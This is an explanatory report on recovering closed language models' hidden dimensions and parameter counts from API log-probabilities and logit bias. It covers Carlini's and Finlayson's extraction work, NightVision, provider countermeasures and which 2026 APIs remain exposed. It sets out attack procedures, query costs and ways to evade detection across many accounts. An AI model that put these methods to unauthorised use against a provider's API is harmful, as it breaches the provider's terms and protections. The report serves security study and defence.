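OpenAI confirmed that all five recovered hidden dimensions were exactly right. This is unusually good evidence, since outsiders normally can't check estimates for a closed model. OpenAI had never before confirmed the sizes of ada, babbage and babbage-002, but it had retired all three models by the time the paper came out, so Carlini and colleagues saw no harm in publishing their sizes. They withheld the two GPT-3.5 Turbo figures at OpenAI's request.

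They extracted the full matrix only from ada and babbage, for $16 in total. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, after they allowed for the unknown matrix **G**. They did not extract the other three matrices, to protect the weights. According to one sentence in the paper, the full extraction worked on all five models, but the results table lists these three as not attempted. The cost given in the abstract for GPT-3.5 Turbo, under $2,000, fits the instruct version. The 1106 version would have cost four times as much.

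The data from ada and babbage also showed the loss of one dimension, which indicates that the models use LayerNorm. This was expected, because GPT-3 has almost the same architecture as GPT-2.

None of the five OpenAI models was a leading model, even at the time. Carlini and colleagues list GPT-4 and PaLM 2 among the models vulnerable to the method through their APIs, but they publish no measurement of either. The five were the only production models they had permission to test.

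### An independent estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo

Finlayson and colleagues measured another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, labelled 0125, between 1 and 19 February 2024. OpenAI's API did not always give the same answer to the same query. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware and producing slightly different probabilities. This was a problem because combining logits from different copies would give a vector that no single copy had produced.

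They solved this by leaving the two most likely tokens unbiased and biasing only three others. A bias on other tokens does not change the gap between the two unbiased log-probabilities, so they could use this gap to group the replies by the copy that produced them. This method requires more queries. If there are four copies, a complete output takes about 133,000 queries on average, compared with 25,000 from an API that always gives the same answer.

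Researchers collected nearly 6,000 outputs for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which the researchers took as an upper limit on the hidden dimension. Their published estimate of 4,096 is a guess based on that limit. They argued that developers traditionally choose powers of two and that corrupted outputs could explain the excess, since about 504 of them would make 4,096 look like 4,600.

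That would mean about one output in twelve was corrupted, which is a lot. The argument from powers of two is also weaker than it looks, because babbage-002, another OpenAI model from the same period, has a hidden dimension of 1,536, or 3 × 512. A hidden dimension of 9 × 512 = 4,608 would fit the same pattern, fall inside the observed range, and require no corrupted outputs. In 2025, Nazir and colleagues, including Finlayson, used a figure of about 4,600 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to calculate the cost of queries.

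OpenAI's confirmation concerns unpublished numbers for other versions of the model, so it does not establish that the hidden size is 4,096. The public evidence supports "at most about 4,650" better than 4,096, and any parameter count calculated from 4,096 is uncertain for the same reason.

### Permission, disclosure and deletion

Carlini and colleagues say on their website that they had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of production models. They had a working demonstration in November and notified the affected companies in December. They also notified several popular services that were not vulnerable, in case a variant of the method worked there. Anthropic, for example, had never offered logit bias, so the method could not work on its models.

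The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything from its models, and checked the results with the company afterwards. They then waited the usual 90 days before publishing. Google changed its API at the end of this period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities.

Carlini and colleagues deleted all the data they had collected from OpenAI's models, including the GPT-3.5 log-probabilities. They later regretted the timing, because they devised their test for LayerNorm only after the deletion and so could not run it on the GPT-3.5 models.

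## How many parameters does a given hidden dimension imply?

OpenAI confirmed that its old models ada and babbage had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. To turn a hidden dimension into a parameter count, you also need to know how many layers the model has and what each layer contains. Outsiders can look these up for an open model but have to guess them for a closed one.

### Counting the weights of a dense model

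Most of a dense transformer's weights belong to a few matrices that recur in every layer, and the sides of these matrices are multiples of the hidden dimension *h*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count them for the design that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share:

- Attention uses four *h* × *h* matrices. Three turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value, which control how much each token draws on the others, and one converts the result back. That makes 4*h*² weights.
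- The feed-forward block uses two matrices. One expands the vector from *h* entries to 4*h*, and the other shrinks it again. That makes 8*h*² weights.

A layer therefore has about 12*h*² weights, and a model with *L* layers has

parameters ≈ 12*Lh*², plus embeddings.

The embeddings are a lookup table with one vector of length *h* for each vocabulary token and, in these models, one for each position in the prompt. The same table serves as the output projection matrix, so its parameters count only once.

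*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) lists the shapes of eight GPT-3 models, which makes the formula easy to check. The table below gives parameters in billions and assumes GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

| Model | *h* | Layers | 12*Lh*² | Embeddings | Sum | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Medium | 1,024 | 24 | 0.302 | 0.054 | 0.356 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3 XL | 2,048 | 24 | 1.208 | 0.107 | 1.315 | 1.3 |
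| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 96 | 173.9 | 0.6 | 174.6 | 175 |

All eight models have different hidden dimensions. Ada's dimension matches only GPT-3 Medium and babbage's matches only GPT-3 XL, so if both models belong to this list, they have about 0.35 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, respectively. OpenAI confirmed the dimensions but not the parameter counts, though the match is hard to doubt for models of that generation.

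The third confirmed hidden dimension is 1,536, for babbage-002, whose name suggests that it succeeded babbage. Even this exact figure doesn't settle whether OpenAI shrank the model, because it doesn't determine the number of layers. GPT-3 Large has the same hidden dimension, with 24 layers and 760 million parameters, but babbage-002 is a later model and may have a different depth. With 24 layers, babbage-002 would have 0.68 billion weights in its layers, a little over half of babbage's 1.2 billion, and it would need 43 layers to match babbage.

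### The modern layer

Many newer models change both parts of the layer. Attention works in parallel units called heads, and grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one key and one value, which makes the key and value matrices smaller. The feed-forward block gains a third matrix, which acts as a gate on the other two. Ellis and colleagues use this formula for such models:

parameters = 2*nh* + *L*(2 + 2*k* + 3*f*)*h*² + (2*L* + 1)*h*.

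Here *n* is the vocabulary size, *k* is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads, and *f* is the inner width of the feed-forward block divided by *h*. The first term counts the lookup table and the output projection matrix, which these models store separately. The last term counts normalisation weights and is negligible.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256. Its *k* is 1/4 and its *f* is 3.5, so the bracket comes to 2 + 0.5 + 10.5 = 13. The layers then hold 6.98 billion weights and the two vocabulary matrices hold 1.05 billion. The total of 8.03 billion matches the model's actual size.

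This coefficient, 13, is close to the old one, 12, but that is partly a coincidence of the example. The same bracket comes to about 10.7 for Llama 3.2 3B and 19.8 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an Alibaba model with an unusually wide feed-forward block. Ellis and colleagues use Llama's ratios when they don't know a model's own. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, that default would leave out a third of the weights in the layers, even if the hidden dimension and depth were exactly right.

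Vocabulary can matter as much in a small model. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes the XGLM family, whose smallest model has the same 24 layers and hidden dimension of 1,024 as GPT-3 Medium. It has 564 million parameters, nearly half of them in the embedding table, because it covers many languages and needs a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. At GPT-3's full size, embeddings are well under 1% of the total, so an outsider can ignore them.

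### Guessing the number of layers

The XGLM family also has two models with a hidden dimension of 2,048. One has 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters, and the other has 48 layers and 2.9 billion. The same researchers trained both for the same paper.

Outsiders therefore rely on the ratio of hidden dimension to layers, which varies less than either number alone. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the researchers recommend keeping this ratio fixed across a family of models, since the parameter count then determines both dimensions. The reasoning also runs backwards. If the ratio is *r*, then *L* = *h*/*r*, and

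parameters ≈ 12*h*³/*r*.

Because the estimated parameter count scales with the cube of *h*, an error in *h* produces a larger percentage error in the count. Reading 4,608 as 4,096 understates *h* by 11% but lowers the estimated count by 30%.

Choosing *r* is harder, because models of quite different shapes perform about equally well. Kaplan and colleagues varied *r* 40-fold at a fixed parameter count and saw only slight changes in loss, the standard measure of prediction error. A model with 6 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,288 had a loss within 3% of that of one with 48 layers and a hidden dimension of 1,600.

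Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give a reason to expect a preferred ratio anyway. They model the loss as a sum of terms, including one proportional to 1/*h* and another proportional to 1/*L*. With the parameter count fixed, the sum is smallest at a constant ratio of *h* to *L*. Their fit to the Chinchilla models, a family trained to study scaling, puts the best ratio at about 64. The optimum is very flat, and any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the loss by less than 5% of the part that a better model could remove. The value of 64 also depends on fitted coefficients, which Liu and Gore expect to change with architecture and data.

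For a dense model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, the ratios give these results:

| Ratio | Layers | Weights in the layers | Where the ratio comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 205 | 41 billion | Deep end of Liu and Gore's flat range |
| 43 | 95 | 19 billion | GPT-3 Medium, XGLM 2.9B |
| 64 | 64 | 13 billion | Liu and Gore's optimum |
| 128 | 32 | 6.4 billion | GPT-3 6.7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| 180 | 23 | 4.6 billion | Wide end of Liu and Gore's flat range |

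Developers' actual choices span a much narrower range than this ninefold one. In Ellis and colleagues' collection, the dense models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 come from five families, and all have between 32 and 40 layers and between 7.3 and 9.7 billion parameters. The dense models with a hidden dimension of 2,048 vary more, with between 16 and 40 layers and between 1.2 and 3.1 billion parameters.

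The optimum of 64 is thus a poor guide to what developers build at a hidden dimension of 4,096. It would also have been misleading for GPT-3, whose hidden dimension of 12,288 and a ratio of 64 would together imply 348 billion parameters, twice the true figure. Brown and colleagues chose their models' shapes for computational efficiency and to spread the work evenly across GPUs, believing that loss was not very sensitive to shape.

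The best ratio of hidden dimension to layer count may also vary with scale. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 models of up to 7 billion parameters and concluded that the best hidden dimension grows much faster with training compute than the best depth. By their exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute calls for a hidden dimension about ten times larger but only 2.3 times as many layers. At around 7 billion parameters, their 32-layer model clearly beat their 64-layer one. The GPT-3 family fits this pattern, since its ratio rises from about 43 in GPT-3 Medium to 128 in the three largest models. If the pattern holds, an outsider estimating the size of a wide model should assume a higher ratio, and so fewer parameters, than narrow models would suggest.

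A dense model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 probably has 7 to 10 billion parameters if the developer followed public practice. A developer that chose an unusual shape could go well outside that range with little loss of quality. Timing measurements can provide a separate estimate of depth, though it has its own errors.

### Why experts break the link

All of this assumes one feed-forward block per layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, the developer chooses the number and size of the experts, and neither choice affects the size of the vector that reaches the output layer.

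Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has a hidden dimension of 2,048 and 48 layers. Each layer has 128 experts and uses 8 of them per token. Each expert has an inner width of 768, so *f* is 0.375. In the modern formula, 3*f* becomes 3 × 128 × 0.375 = 144 for total parameters and 3 × 8 × 0.375 = 9 for active ones, compared with 10.5 for the dense Llama 3.1 8B. The feed-forward part therefore does about as much computation per token, relative to the hidden dimension, as in an ordinary dense model, while the experts together store 29 billion weights. The rest of the model has about 1.5 billion.

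The next table groups models by hidden dimension. Ellis and colleagues took the figures for the Granite, Llama 3.2, Qwen and OLMoE models from published configuration files. The two unnamed 2026 models come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of open models.

| Hidden dimension | Model | Type | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
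| 1,024 | GPT-3 Medium | Dense | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | Granite 3.0 1B-A400M | MoE | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| 2,048 | Llama 3.2 1B | Dense | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 2,048 | Qwen 2.5 3B | Dense | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 2,048 | OLMoE 1B-7B | MoE | 6.92 | 1.28 |
| 2,048 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 30.5 | 3.4 |
| 4,096 | GPT-3 6.7B | Dense | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 4,096 | Qwen 3.5 9B | Dense | 9.65 | 9.65 |
| 4,096 | NVIDIA vision-language model, October 2026 | MoE | 120 | 12 |
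| 7,168 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MoE | 1,600 | 49 |
| 7,168 | Kimi K3 | MoE | 2,800 | 104 |
| 8,192 | LLaMA-65B | Dense | 65 | 65 |
| 8,192 | Meta model, October 2026 | MoE | 816 | 42 |

At a hidden dimension of 2,048, total parameters differ by a factor of 25, while active parameters differ by less than a factor of three at every hidden dimension in the table. With so few models this is only a rough regularity, but it suggests that the hidden dimension can help estimate active parameters and is of very little use for estimating the total. At 8,192, Meta's newer model stores over twelve times as many weights as LLaMA-65B but uses fewer per token.

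The ratio of hidden dimension to number of layers is 77 in Kimi K3, 118 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 132 in Meta's 2026 model, close to the values for dense models, so depth is not the cause. An outsider could guess the depth of these models about as well as that of a dense model and still be unable to estimate the total parameter count.

Several designs from 2026 make parameter count even harder to infer from the hidden dimension. The NVIDIA model compresses each vector from 4,096 entries to 1,024 before sending it to the experts, so the size of its experts no longer follows from the hidden dimension. A model from the Chinese company Meituan has 1.6 trillion parameters, but about 135 billion of them are in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, outside the layers. GLM-5.4, also a Chinese model, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. A timing measurement would presumably reflect the 106 layers of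 computation each token passes through, but the model stores only 78 layers of weights.

### What 4,096 would mean for GPT-3.5 Turbo

Finlayson and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension at 4,096 and inferred that the model probably had around 7 billion active parameters. They reasoned that most known transformers with that hidden dimension are about that size, and that a very different parameter count would make the model abnormally narrow or wide, which often hurts performance. They added that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts.

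The argument from known models is sound but limited. OpenAI itself had built a dense model with 6.7 billion parameters and a hidden size of 4,096. The argument from performance is weak, because Kaplan and colleagues found that varying a model's shape reduced performance only slightly.

The parameter estimate is also uncertain because a hidden dimension of 4,608 fits the measurement at least as well as 4,096. A dense model with a hidden dimension of 4,608 would have about 9 billion weights in its layers if the ratio of hidden dimension to number of layers were 128, and 18 billion if it were 64. Even 20 billion, a figure that once circulated for GPT-3.5 Turbo, would require fewer than 80 layers, which is unremarkable by Liu and Gore's standard.

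A mixture-of-experts design widens the range of possible parameter counts further. If OpenAI had taken the shape of Llama 3.1 8B, replaced each feed-forward block with eight copies and used two of them per token, the model would have 47 billion total parameters and 14 billion active ones, almost the same as Mixtral 8x7B. An API customer would still measure a hidden dimension of 4,096. With many small experts, as in the NVIDIA model, the total could pass 100 billion. Around 7 to 20 billion active parameters is therefore plausible for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the public evidence puts no useful limit on the total.

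### What a hidden dimension does establish

A hidden dimension is much more useful for ruling models out than for estimating their parameter counts. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values in a model's matrices but not their dimensions, so two models with different hidden dimensions cannot be fine-tuned versions of each other. If GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension was at most 4,650, the version that Finlayson and colleagues measured was not a fine-tuned version of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, whose hidden dimension is 12,288. It could still have been a mixture of experts with 175 billion parameters in total.

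The same test can check a company's claim that it serves a particular open model. If the API returns enough log-probabilities and the number of independent directions stops growing at 4,096, the company is not serving Kimi K3. A provider could defeat the check by padding its outputs to make a model look wider than it is, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2 Small.

Two models with the same hidden dimension may still be different models, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are. An outsider can tell such models apart by comparing the spaces their logits fill, because the logits of two separately trained models almost never fill the same *h*-dimensional space. Finlayson and colleagues took one output from a training checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and tried to rebuild it from the outputs of various Pythia models. This worked only with outputs from that same checkpoint, and failed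 even with those from the checkpoints just before and after it.

This makes the space useful for detecting unannounced updates. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the space does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the provider has changed the output projection matrix, most likely by retraining the whole model. Comparing spaces is less useful for detecting that a provider has copied someone else's model, because even a little fine-tuning changes the space.

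## Which API changes stop the attack, and what do they cost?

The 2024 method needs accurate scores for more than *h* tokens on each of more than *h* prompts, where *h* is the hidden dimension. A provider can withhold the scores, make them less accurate, or change the model's last layer so that the method gives the wrong value for *h*.

### Removing logit bias, or keeping only a ban list

The simplest countermeasure is to remove logit bias, so that an outsider can no longer choose which tokens become visible. The top 20 log-probabilities are not enough by themselves to determine the hidden dimension, even over millions of prompts, because each new prompt adds at most 20 equations but *h* new unknowns, the entries of its final hidden vector. Any such table of scores is consistent with a hidden dimension of 20. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an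 API without logit bias. Ellis and colleagues have since estimated hidden dimensions without it, but at a much higher cost and with larger errors.

Customers would lose logit bias, which is a useful setting. An OpenAI help page that was still current in December 2026 gives three examples of its use: stopping the model from writing "time", steering it from "pot" towards a word like "saucepan", and making "microwave" more likely. Researchers also use logit bias to force answers into a required form and to imitate fine-tuning by adjusting the model's scores.

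Carlini and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which customers can only submit a list of banned tokens. This would keep OpenAI's first two examples but lose the third, as well as the imitation of fine-tuning. They expected it to prevent the attack, and it does stop the reference-token method, since a ban cannot lift a chosen token into view. But their own trick with a bias of −1 works equally well with a ban. If the top token's log-probability is *y* before the ban on token *t* and *y*′ after it, then

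probability of *t* = 1 − exp(*y* − *y*′).

In the toy vocabulary with logits 2, 1 and 0, banning the middle token raises the top token's log-probability from −0.408 to −0.127. From this change, the formula correctly gives the middle token a probability of 0.245. It would be imprecise for very unlikely tokens, as the original trick was, but the API still leaks information about token probabilities.

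A ban list, or any other feature that restricts answers to permitted tokens, is safe only if the provider withholds log-probabilities or computes them before applying the restriction. If the API returns no log-probabilities and always picks the most likely token, an attacker can use a ban list to learn only how the model ranks its tokens.

### Separating the bias from the log-probabilities

A provider can also keep both settings but block requests that use them together. OpenAI did something similar in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with "echo" but still let them use each setting alone. Echo returned the prompt along with the answer, so combining it with log-probabilities exposed scores at every position of the prompt.

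Under this rule, the outsider can still search for logits by trial and error, but can't easily use long forced answers because they must see each reply before choosing the next biases. With GPT-3.5 Turbo's overhead, the search uses about 33 tokens per logit, more than 100 times as many as the reference-token method with 50-token answers.

That still comes to only a few hundred dollars for a hidden dimension of 4,096. The 65 million queries are a bigger obstacle, but an account allowed 10,000 requests a minute could send them in four and a half days.

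The protection is even weaker if someone has already mapped the space that the model's logits fill and shared the result. For a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, recovering one complete output takes about 370,000 queries without this map and about 15,000 with it.

Another variant accepts both settings in one request but reports the log-probabilities from before the bias was applied. The bias then changes what the model writes without revealing any new scores. However, if the API reported the unbiased log-probability of whatever token the model wrote, an outsider could force any token with a bias of 100 and read its score, at one query per logit. The provider must therefore withhold the scores of unlikely tokens even when the model has just produced them.

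### What OpenAI and Google changed in 2024

OpenAI chose to hide the bias, and made the change on 3 March 2024. According to its *Changelog*, it had extended log-probabilities to its chat models only on 15 December 2023, the same month Carlini and colleagues sent out their warnings. Google made its change before OpenAI did. Carlini and colleagues give no exact date for Google's change, but the 90 days they allowed cannot have ended before 29 February, so the two changes were probably only days apart.

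OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention the change; its two entries for March 2024 are both about another product, the Assistants API. Customers worked out what had changed in threads on OpenAI's forum. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer noticed that biases still affected the output but no longer affected the reported log-probabilities, and traced this to 3 March. A poster in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* dated the change to about 4 March and added that the API now returned the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five. In *Logit_bias not working as expected*, a user explained that the old values had let researchers determine model parameters.

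The change mostly hurt people who used a language model as a classifier. Suppose a developer wanted the model's probabilities for the answers A to E on a multiple-choice question. Before March 2024, the developer could add 100 to the logits of all five letters, which made them the five tokens whose probabilities the API returned, without changing their relative odds. Afterwards, the API returned a letter's probability only if the letter was already among the model's 20 most likely tokens.

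The top twenty scores often include all five letters, so raising the limit made up for some of the loss. It helps less when the labels are numerous or unusual. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer sorting headlines by topic asked for a way to request the scores of chosen labels such as "Art" and "Sports". Someone replied that, as far as they understood, OpenAI was deliberately preventing this to protect its models. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs, which makes answers follow a format set by the developer. It can force the model to pick one of the permitted labels, but it does not supply the missing scores.

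### Noise, query limits and detection

A provider could instead add a small random error to every score it returns. If the noise changed with each request, an outsider could easily remove it by repeating the query and averaging the replies. Carlini and colleagues therefore considered noise that is fixed for each prompt. In experiments they describe as preliminary, they simulated this noise on GPT-2, ada and babbage and measured the error in the recovered output projection matrix, but not the effect on the estimated hidden dimension.

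A standard result about random matrices gives a rough estimate of that effect. In a square table with *N* rows, independent noise with standard deviation *s* has singular values of up to about 2*s*√*N*. With 4,200 prompts, 4,200 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.01, that limit is about 1.3. The noise would hide any real direction with a singular value below 1.3, while changing each reported probability by only about 1%. Few customers would notice, except perhaps those who track small shifts in a model's outputs.

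An outsider can overcome modest noise by collecting more data, which makes the measurement more expensive but still possible. Doubling both the number of prompts and the number of tokens roughly doubles the real singular values but multiplies the noise by only about 1.4. Enough noise to prevent the measurement could make the log-probabilities useless to customers too.

Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt would be more secure in principle. If each query reveals five logits and the hidden dimension is 4,096, a limit of 800 queries leaves the outsider with 4,000 logits per prompt, too few to see the drop. Using more prompts doesn't help, because each one has the same shortfall. (Carlini and colleagues write that a limit of this kind hides models of a given hidden dimension "or smaller", but it hides larger ones. A narrower model's drop would still be visible.)

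The limit is awkward to set and enforce, however. If the provider set it just below a fifth of each model's hidden dimension, users could infer the dimension from the limit. A single limit for all models would have to be low enough for the narrowest, which means about 200 queries per prompt for a model of ada's width. One person can open many accounts, so the provider would also have to count queries across all its customers. Carlini and colleagues warn that such a shared record of prompts creates serious privacy risks. Customers who sent the same prompt could also use up one another's allowance.

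Detecting the attack would inconvenience ordinary customers least. Its traffic is unusual because it sends huge numbers of short prompts that differ mainly in their logit biases. But an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts and mix them with normal requests. Carlini and colleagues note that similar detectors for earlier attacks on machine-learning models have often been easy to evade.

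### Changing the model

Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the output projection into two layers with a nonlinear function between them, and making the middle vector longer than the vocabulary. The logits can then vary in as many directions as there are tokens, so the singular values don't drop at *h*.

Using two layers in place of the output projection would take much more computation if the vocabulary is large. In a model shaped like Kimi K3, the second layer would need at least 160,000 × 160,000 weights, or about 26 billion, compared with 1.1 billion in the present output projection matrix. The model would use all of them for every token, which would increase its 104 billion active parameters by about a quarter. A shorter vector between the layers would require fewer weights. An outsider would then measure that vector's length instead of the hidden dimension, which might hide the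 hidden dimension well enough.

Finlayson and colleagues point to existing architectures that avoid the bottleneck, including some that read and write single bytes instead of tokens. There are only 256 possible bytes, and a large model's hidden dimension is much larger than that, so the output layer no longer maps a smaller vector to a larger one. Such models also avoid some problems that large vocabularies cause, but the provider has to train a new model to get this protection.

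Padding requires no retraining. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, whose hidden dimension is 768, look like a model with a hidden dimension of 1,024. They did this in two steps:

1. They added 256 columns to the output projection matrix, perpendicular to the existing ones. They made the new columns small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged, but large enough for their singular values to look real.
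2. Each time the model ran, they extended its final hidden vector with 256 random numbers, which the new columns turned into small changes in the logits.

An outsider who counts directions then finds about 1,024. For a model like Kimi K3, padding the hidden dimension from 7,168 to 8,192 would add 164 million weights, which is negligible.

The same prompt must always get the same random numbers. Otherwise, an outsider with full outputs could subtract one reply from another to the same prompt, which would cancel the real part and leave differences that vary only in the 256 false directions. The outsider could then count those directions and remove them. Padding can only make a model look wider, so the measured value is still an upper limit on the number of dimensions the model uses. Customers lose almost nothing in quality, but they can no longer rely on the measurement to check what a provider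 is serving.

### The case for leaving the leak open

Finlayson and colleagues doubt that providers should close the leak, and prefer to call it a feature. Customers and auditors may come to trust a provider that lets them check for unannounced updates without showing them the weights.

They also consider the harm small. A competitor who learns the hidden dimension can't fully recover the output projection matrix or improve its own model. Full outputs make it cheaper to imitate a model or reconstruct a hidden prompt, but both were already possible. Carlini and colleagues largely agree about the immediate harm, since they see no practical consequences yet from someone learning this one layer. They worry that better attacks may follow now that someone has extracted exact information from a production model.

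So far the evidence supports Finlayson and colleagues on this point, because the 2026 attack on a whole transformer layer needs a kind of access that no API customer has. However, their list of harms leaves out a commercial one. Nikolić suspects that providers hide a model's size because it helps customers work out what the model costs to run, and a provider may have that reason even if nobody can use the size to steal anything.

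The benefit is also limited, because padding or a little fine-tuning defeats the check. The check is better at catching unannounced updates and careless substitutions than deliberate fraud. Such updates and substitutions are still worth catching, and in March 2024 customers of closed models lost a cheap way to do so.

### What the APIs allow in late 2026

The next table lists the relevant settings and whether the 2024 attack, which reads biased log-probabilities, would still work.

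| API | Settings | Would the 2024 attack work? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No log-probabilities, no custom temperature | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning on | No log-probabilities, no custom temperature | No |
| OpenAI: the same three models, with reasoning effort "none" | Up to 20 log-probabilities, temperature 0 to 2, logit bias only if the model supports it | No, but the slower search might |
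| OpenAI: older models without reasoning, such as GPT-4.1 | Up to 20 log-probabilities, temperature 0 to 2, logit bias from −100 to 100 | No, but the slower search might |
| Google: Gemini 3.X | No log-probabilities | No |
| Anthropic | No log-probabilities or logit bias; Opus 4.7 also rejects custom temperatures | No |
| xAI | No logit bias | No |
| Weights & Biases, which hosts open models | Log-probabilities and logit bias | Yes, if the reported values include the bias |

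The OpenAI rows combine the company's guide to GPT-6 with its general reference page, whose settings not every model supports. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, and its changelog entry does not mention any return of log-probabilities. The detail about Opus 4.7 comes from a developer's summary of Anthropic's migration guide, in the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*

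The search needs a temperature of zero. At a fixed higher temperature, the choice of token is partly random, so the outsider has to repeat each query many times. But a high temperature also makes unlikely tokens appear more often in samples, which helps the outsider. Carlini and colleagues had listed unrestricted temperature as another possible source of leaks. OpenAI removed the setting from GPT-6 Astra without giving a reason in its changelog, so the removal may have nothing to do with hiding the model's size.

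Reasoning also makes the attack harder, because a model's hidden reasoning can differ each time. Two requests with the same prompt may produce their first visible token from different hidden vectors, and an attacker who combined their scores would then be mixing two different outputs. Turning reasoning off removes this problem, so models with that option are easier targets.

The 2024 attack would therefore fail on all the closed models in the table. The slower search is most likely to work on OpenAI's older models and on its cheaper GPT-6 models with reasoning off. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If it accepts logit bias, has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and adds seven tokens of overhead to each query, the search would cost about $85. This figure is only an estimate, since neither Carlini and colleagues nor Chen and Gong ran the search on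 a production model.

If OpenAI has kept to its schedule, researchers can no longer repeat the original GPT-3.5 Turbo measurements on its API. The company planned to shut down the 1106 version on 28 September 2026 and the 0125 version, which Finlayson and colleagues measured, on 23 October.

The original attack is most likely to still work at companies that host open models. The API schema of Weights & Biases includes both log-probabilities and logit bias, but it doesn't show whether the bias changes the reported log-probabilities. If it does, a customer could measure a model's hidden dimension cheaply. The developers of these models have already published their dimensions, so a customer could use the measurement to check that the host is running the model it advertises, which is the use Finlayson and colleagues had in mind.

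## What can still be recovered when an API returns one log-probability per token?

The API reports a log-probability only for the token the model generates, so without logit bias an outsider can't choose which tokens' log-probabilities to see. NightVision, the method that Ellis and colleagues published in July 2026, requests the next token so many times that thousands of different tokens appear by chance. It also times the model's response to long prompts to estimate the number of layers and, from that, the parameter count.

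### Collecting scores by chance

With an ordinary prompt, a few likely tokens would come up repeatedly, so NightVision uses prompts that leave the next token as unpredictable as possible. Each prompt is a string of five random characters from groups such as Latin letters, emoji, Hebrew, Braille and mathematical symbols. A program tries random strings, picks the one whose most likely next token has the lowest probability, and then changes single characters to lower that probability further. It keeps the best 20,000 of all the strings it tried.

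Ellis and colleagues also set the temperature to 2, the maximum on most APIs. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a high value makes the probabilities more even. But the choice of prompt matters more. In one of their examples, raising the temperature to 2 reduced the 100 most likely tokens' share of the probability from 68% to 14% after a good prompt, and from 95% to 34% after a poor one.

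The program then samples the next token up to a million times for each prompt and records the log-probability of every token that appears. This gives a table with 20,000 rows, one per prompt, and a column for each vocabulary token, with a gap wherever a token never appeared for a prompt. The spectral analysis needs a complete table, so the program repeatedly deletes the row or column with the largest share of gaps until no gaps remain. The remaining columns form the common set, the tokens seen at least once under every remaining prompt. To reveal a hidden dimension of *h*, the table must keep at least *h* rows and *h* columns, and preferably more.

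### Why the number of samples grows so fast

A token is useful only if it turns up under every prompt that stays in the table. Suppose that all *n* tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. After *N* samples, the chance that a given token has not appeared under a given prompt is (1 − 1/*n*)ᴺ. With *D* prompts, the expected number of tokens that have appeared under all of them is

*n* × [1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ᴺ]ᴰ.

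For a vocabulary of 100,000 and 20,000 prompts, the formula gives these results:

| Samples per prompt | Tokens seen under every prompt |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0 |
| 800,000 | about 120 |
| 900,000 | about 8,500 |
| 1,000,000 | about 40,000 |

After half a million samples per prompt, a given token is missing from under 1% of the 20,000 prompts. That could still be nearly 200 prompts, and missing from just one excludes the token from the common set. Reaching 4,096 common tokens takes about 874,000 samples per prompt, or 17 billion in all. Ellis and colleagues prove that a total of roughly *n* × *D* × ln *D* samples is enough. The number of prompts must be at least the hidden dimension, so a wider model needs more prompts as well as a larger common set.

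Real models need more samples than this because their tokens are not equally likely. A token with a tenth of the average probability takes about ten times as many samples to find, and each token added to the common set tends to be rarer than the last. Deleting the most troublesome prompts helps because the remaining tokens then have to appear under fewer prompts. In a test on SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model, the number of samples needed was below the theoretical limit for the full set of prompts and within a small factor of it.

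### Reading the hidden dimension from the table

The singular values of NightVision's table decline smoothly into the rounding noise, without the sharp drop that marked the hidden dimension in the 2024 attack.

Ellis and colleagues square each singular value and take the arctangent of the result. This brings all the large values close to the arctangent's upper limit, about 1.57, and leaves the small ones almost unchanged. The resulting curve is flat at first and then bends downwards. Their program uses the slope of the curve to find lower and upper limits for the hidden dimension, then picks the point of sharpest bend between them. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, the limits were 3,585 and 4,730, and the sharpest bend was very close to the true value.

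The program then rounds the raw estimate up to a multiple of 128, so an "exact" result means that the estimate was either the correct multiple or less than 128 below it.

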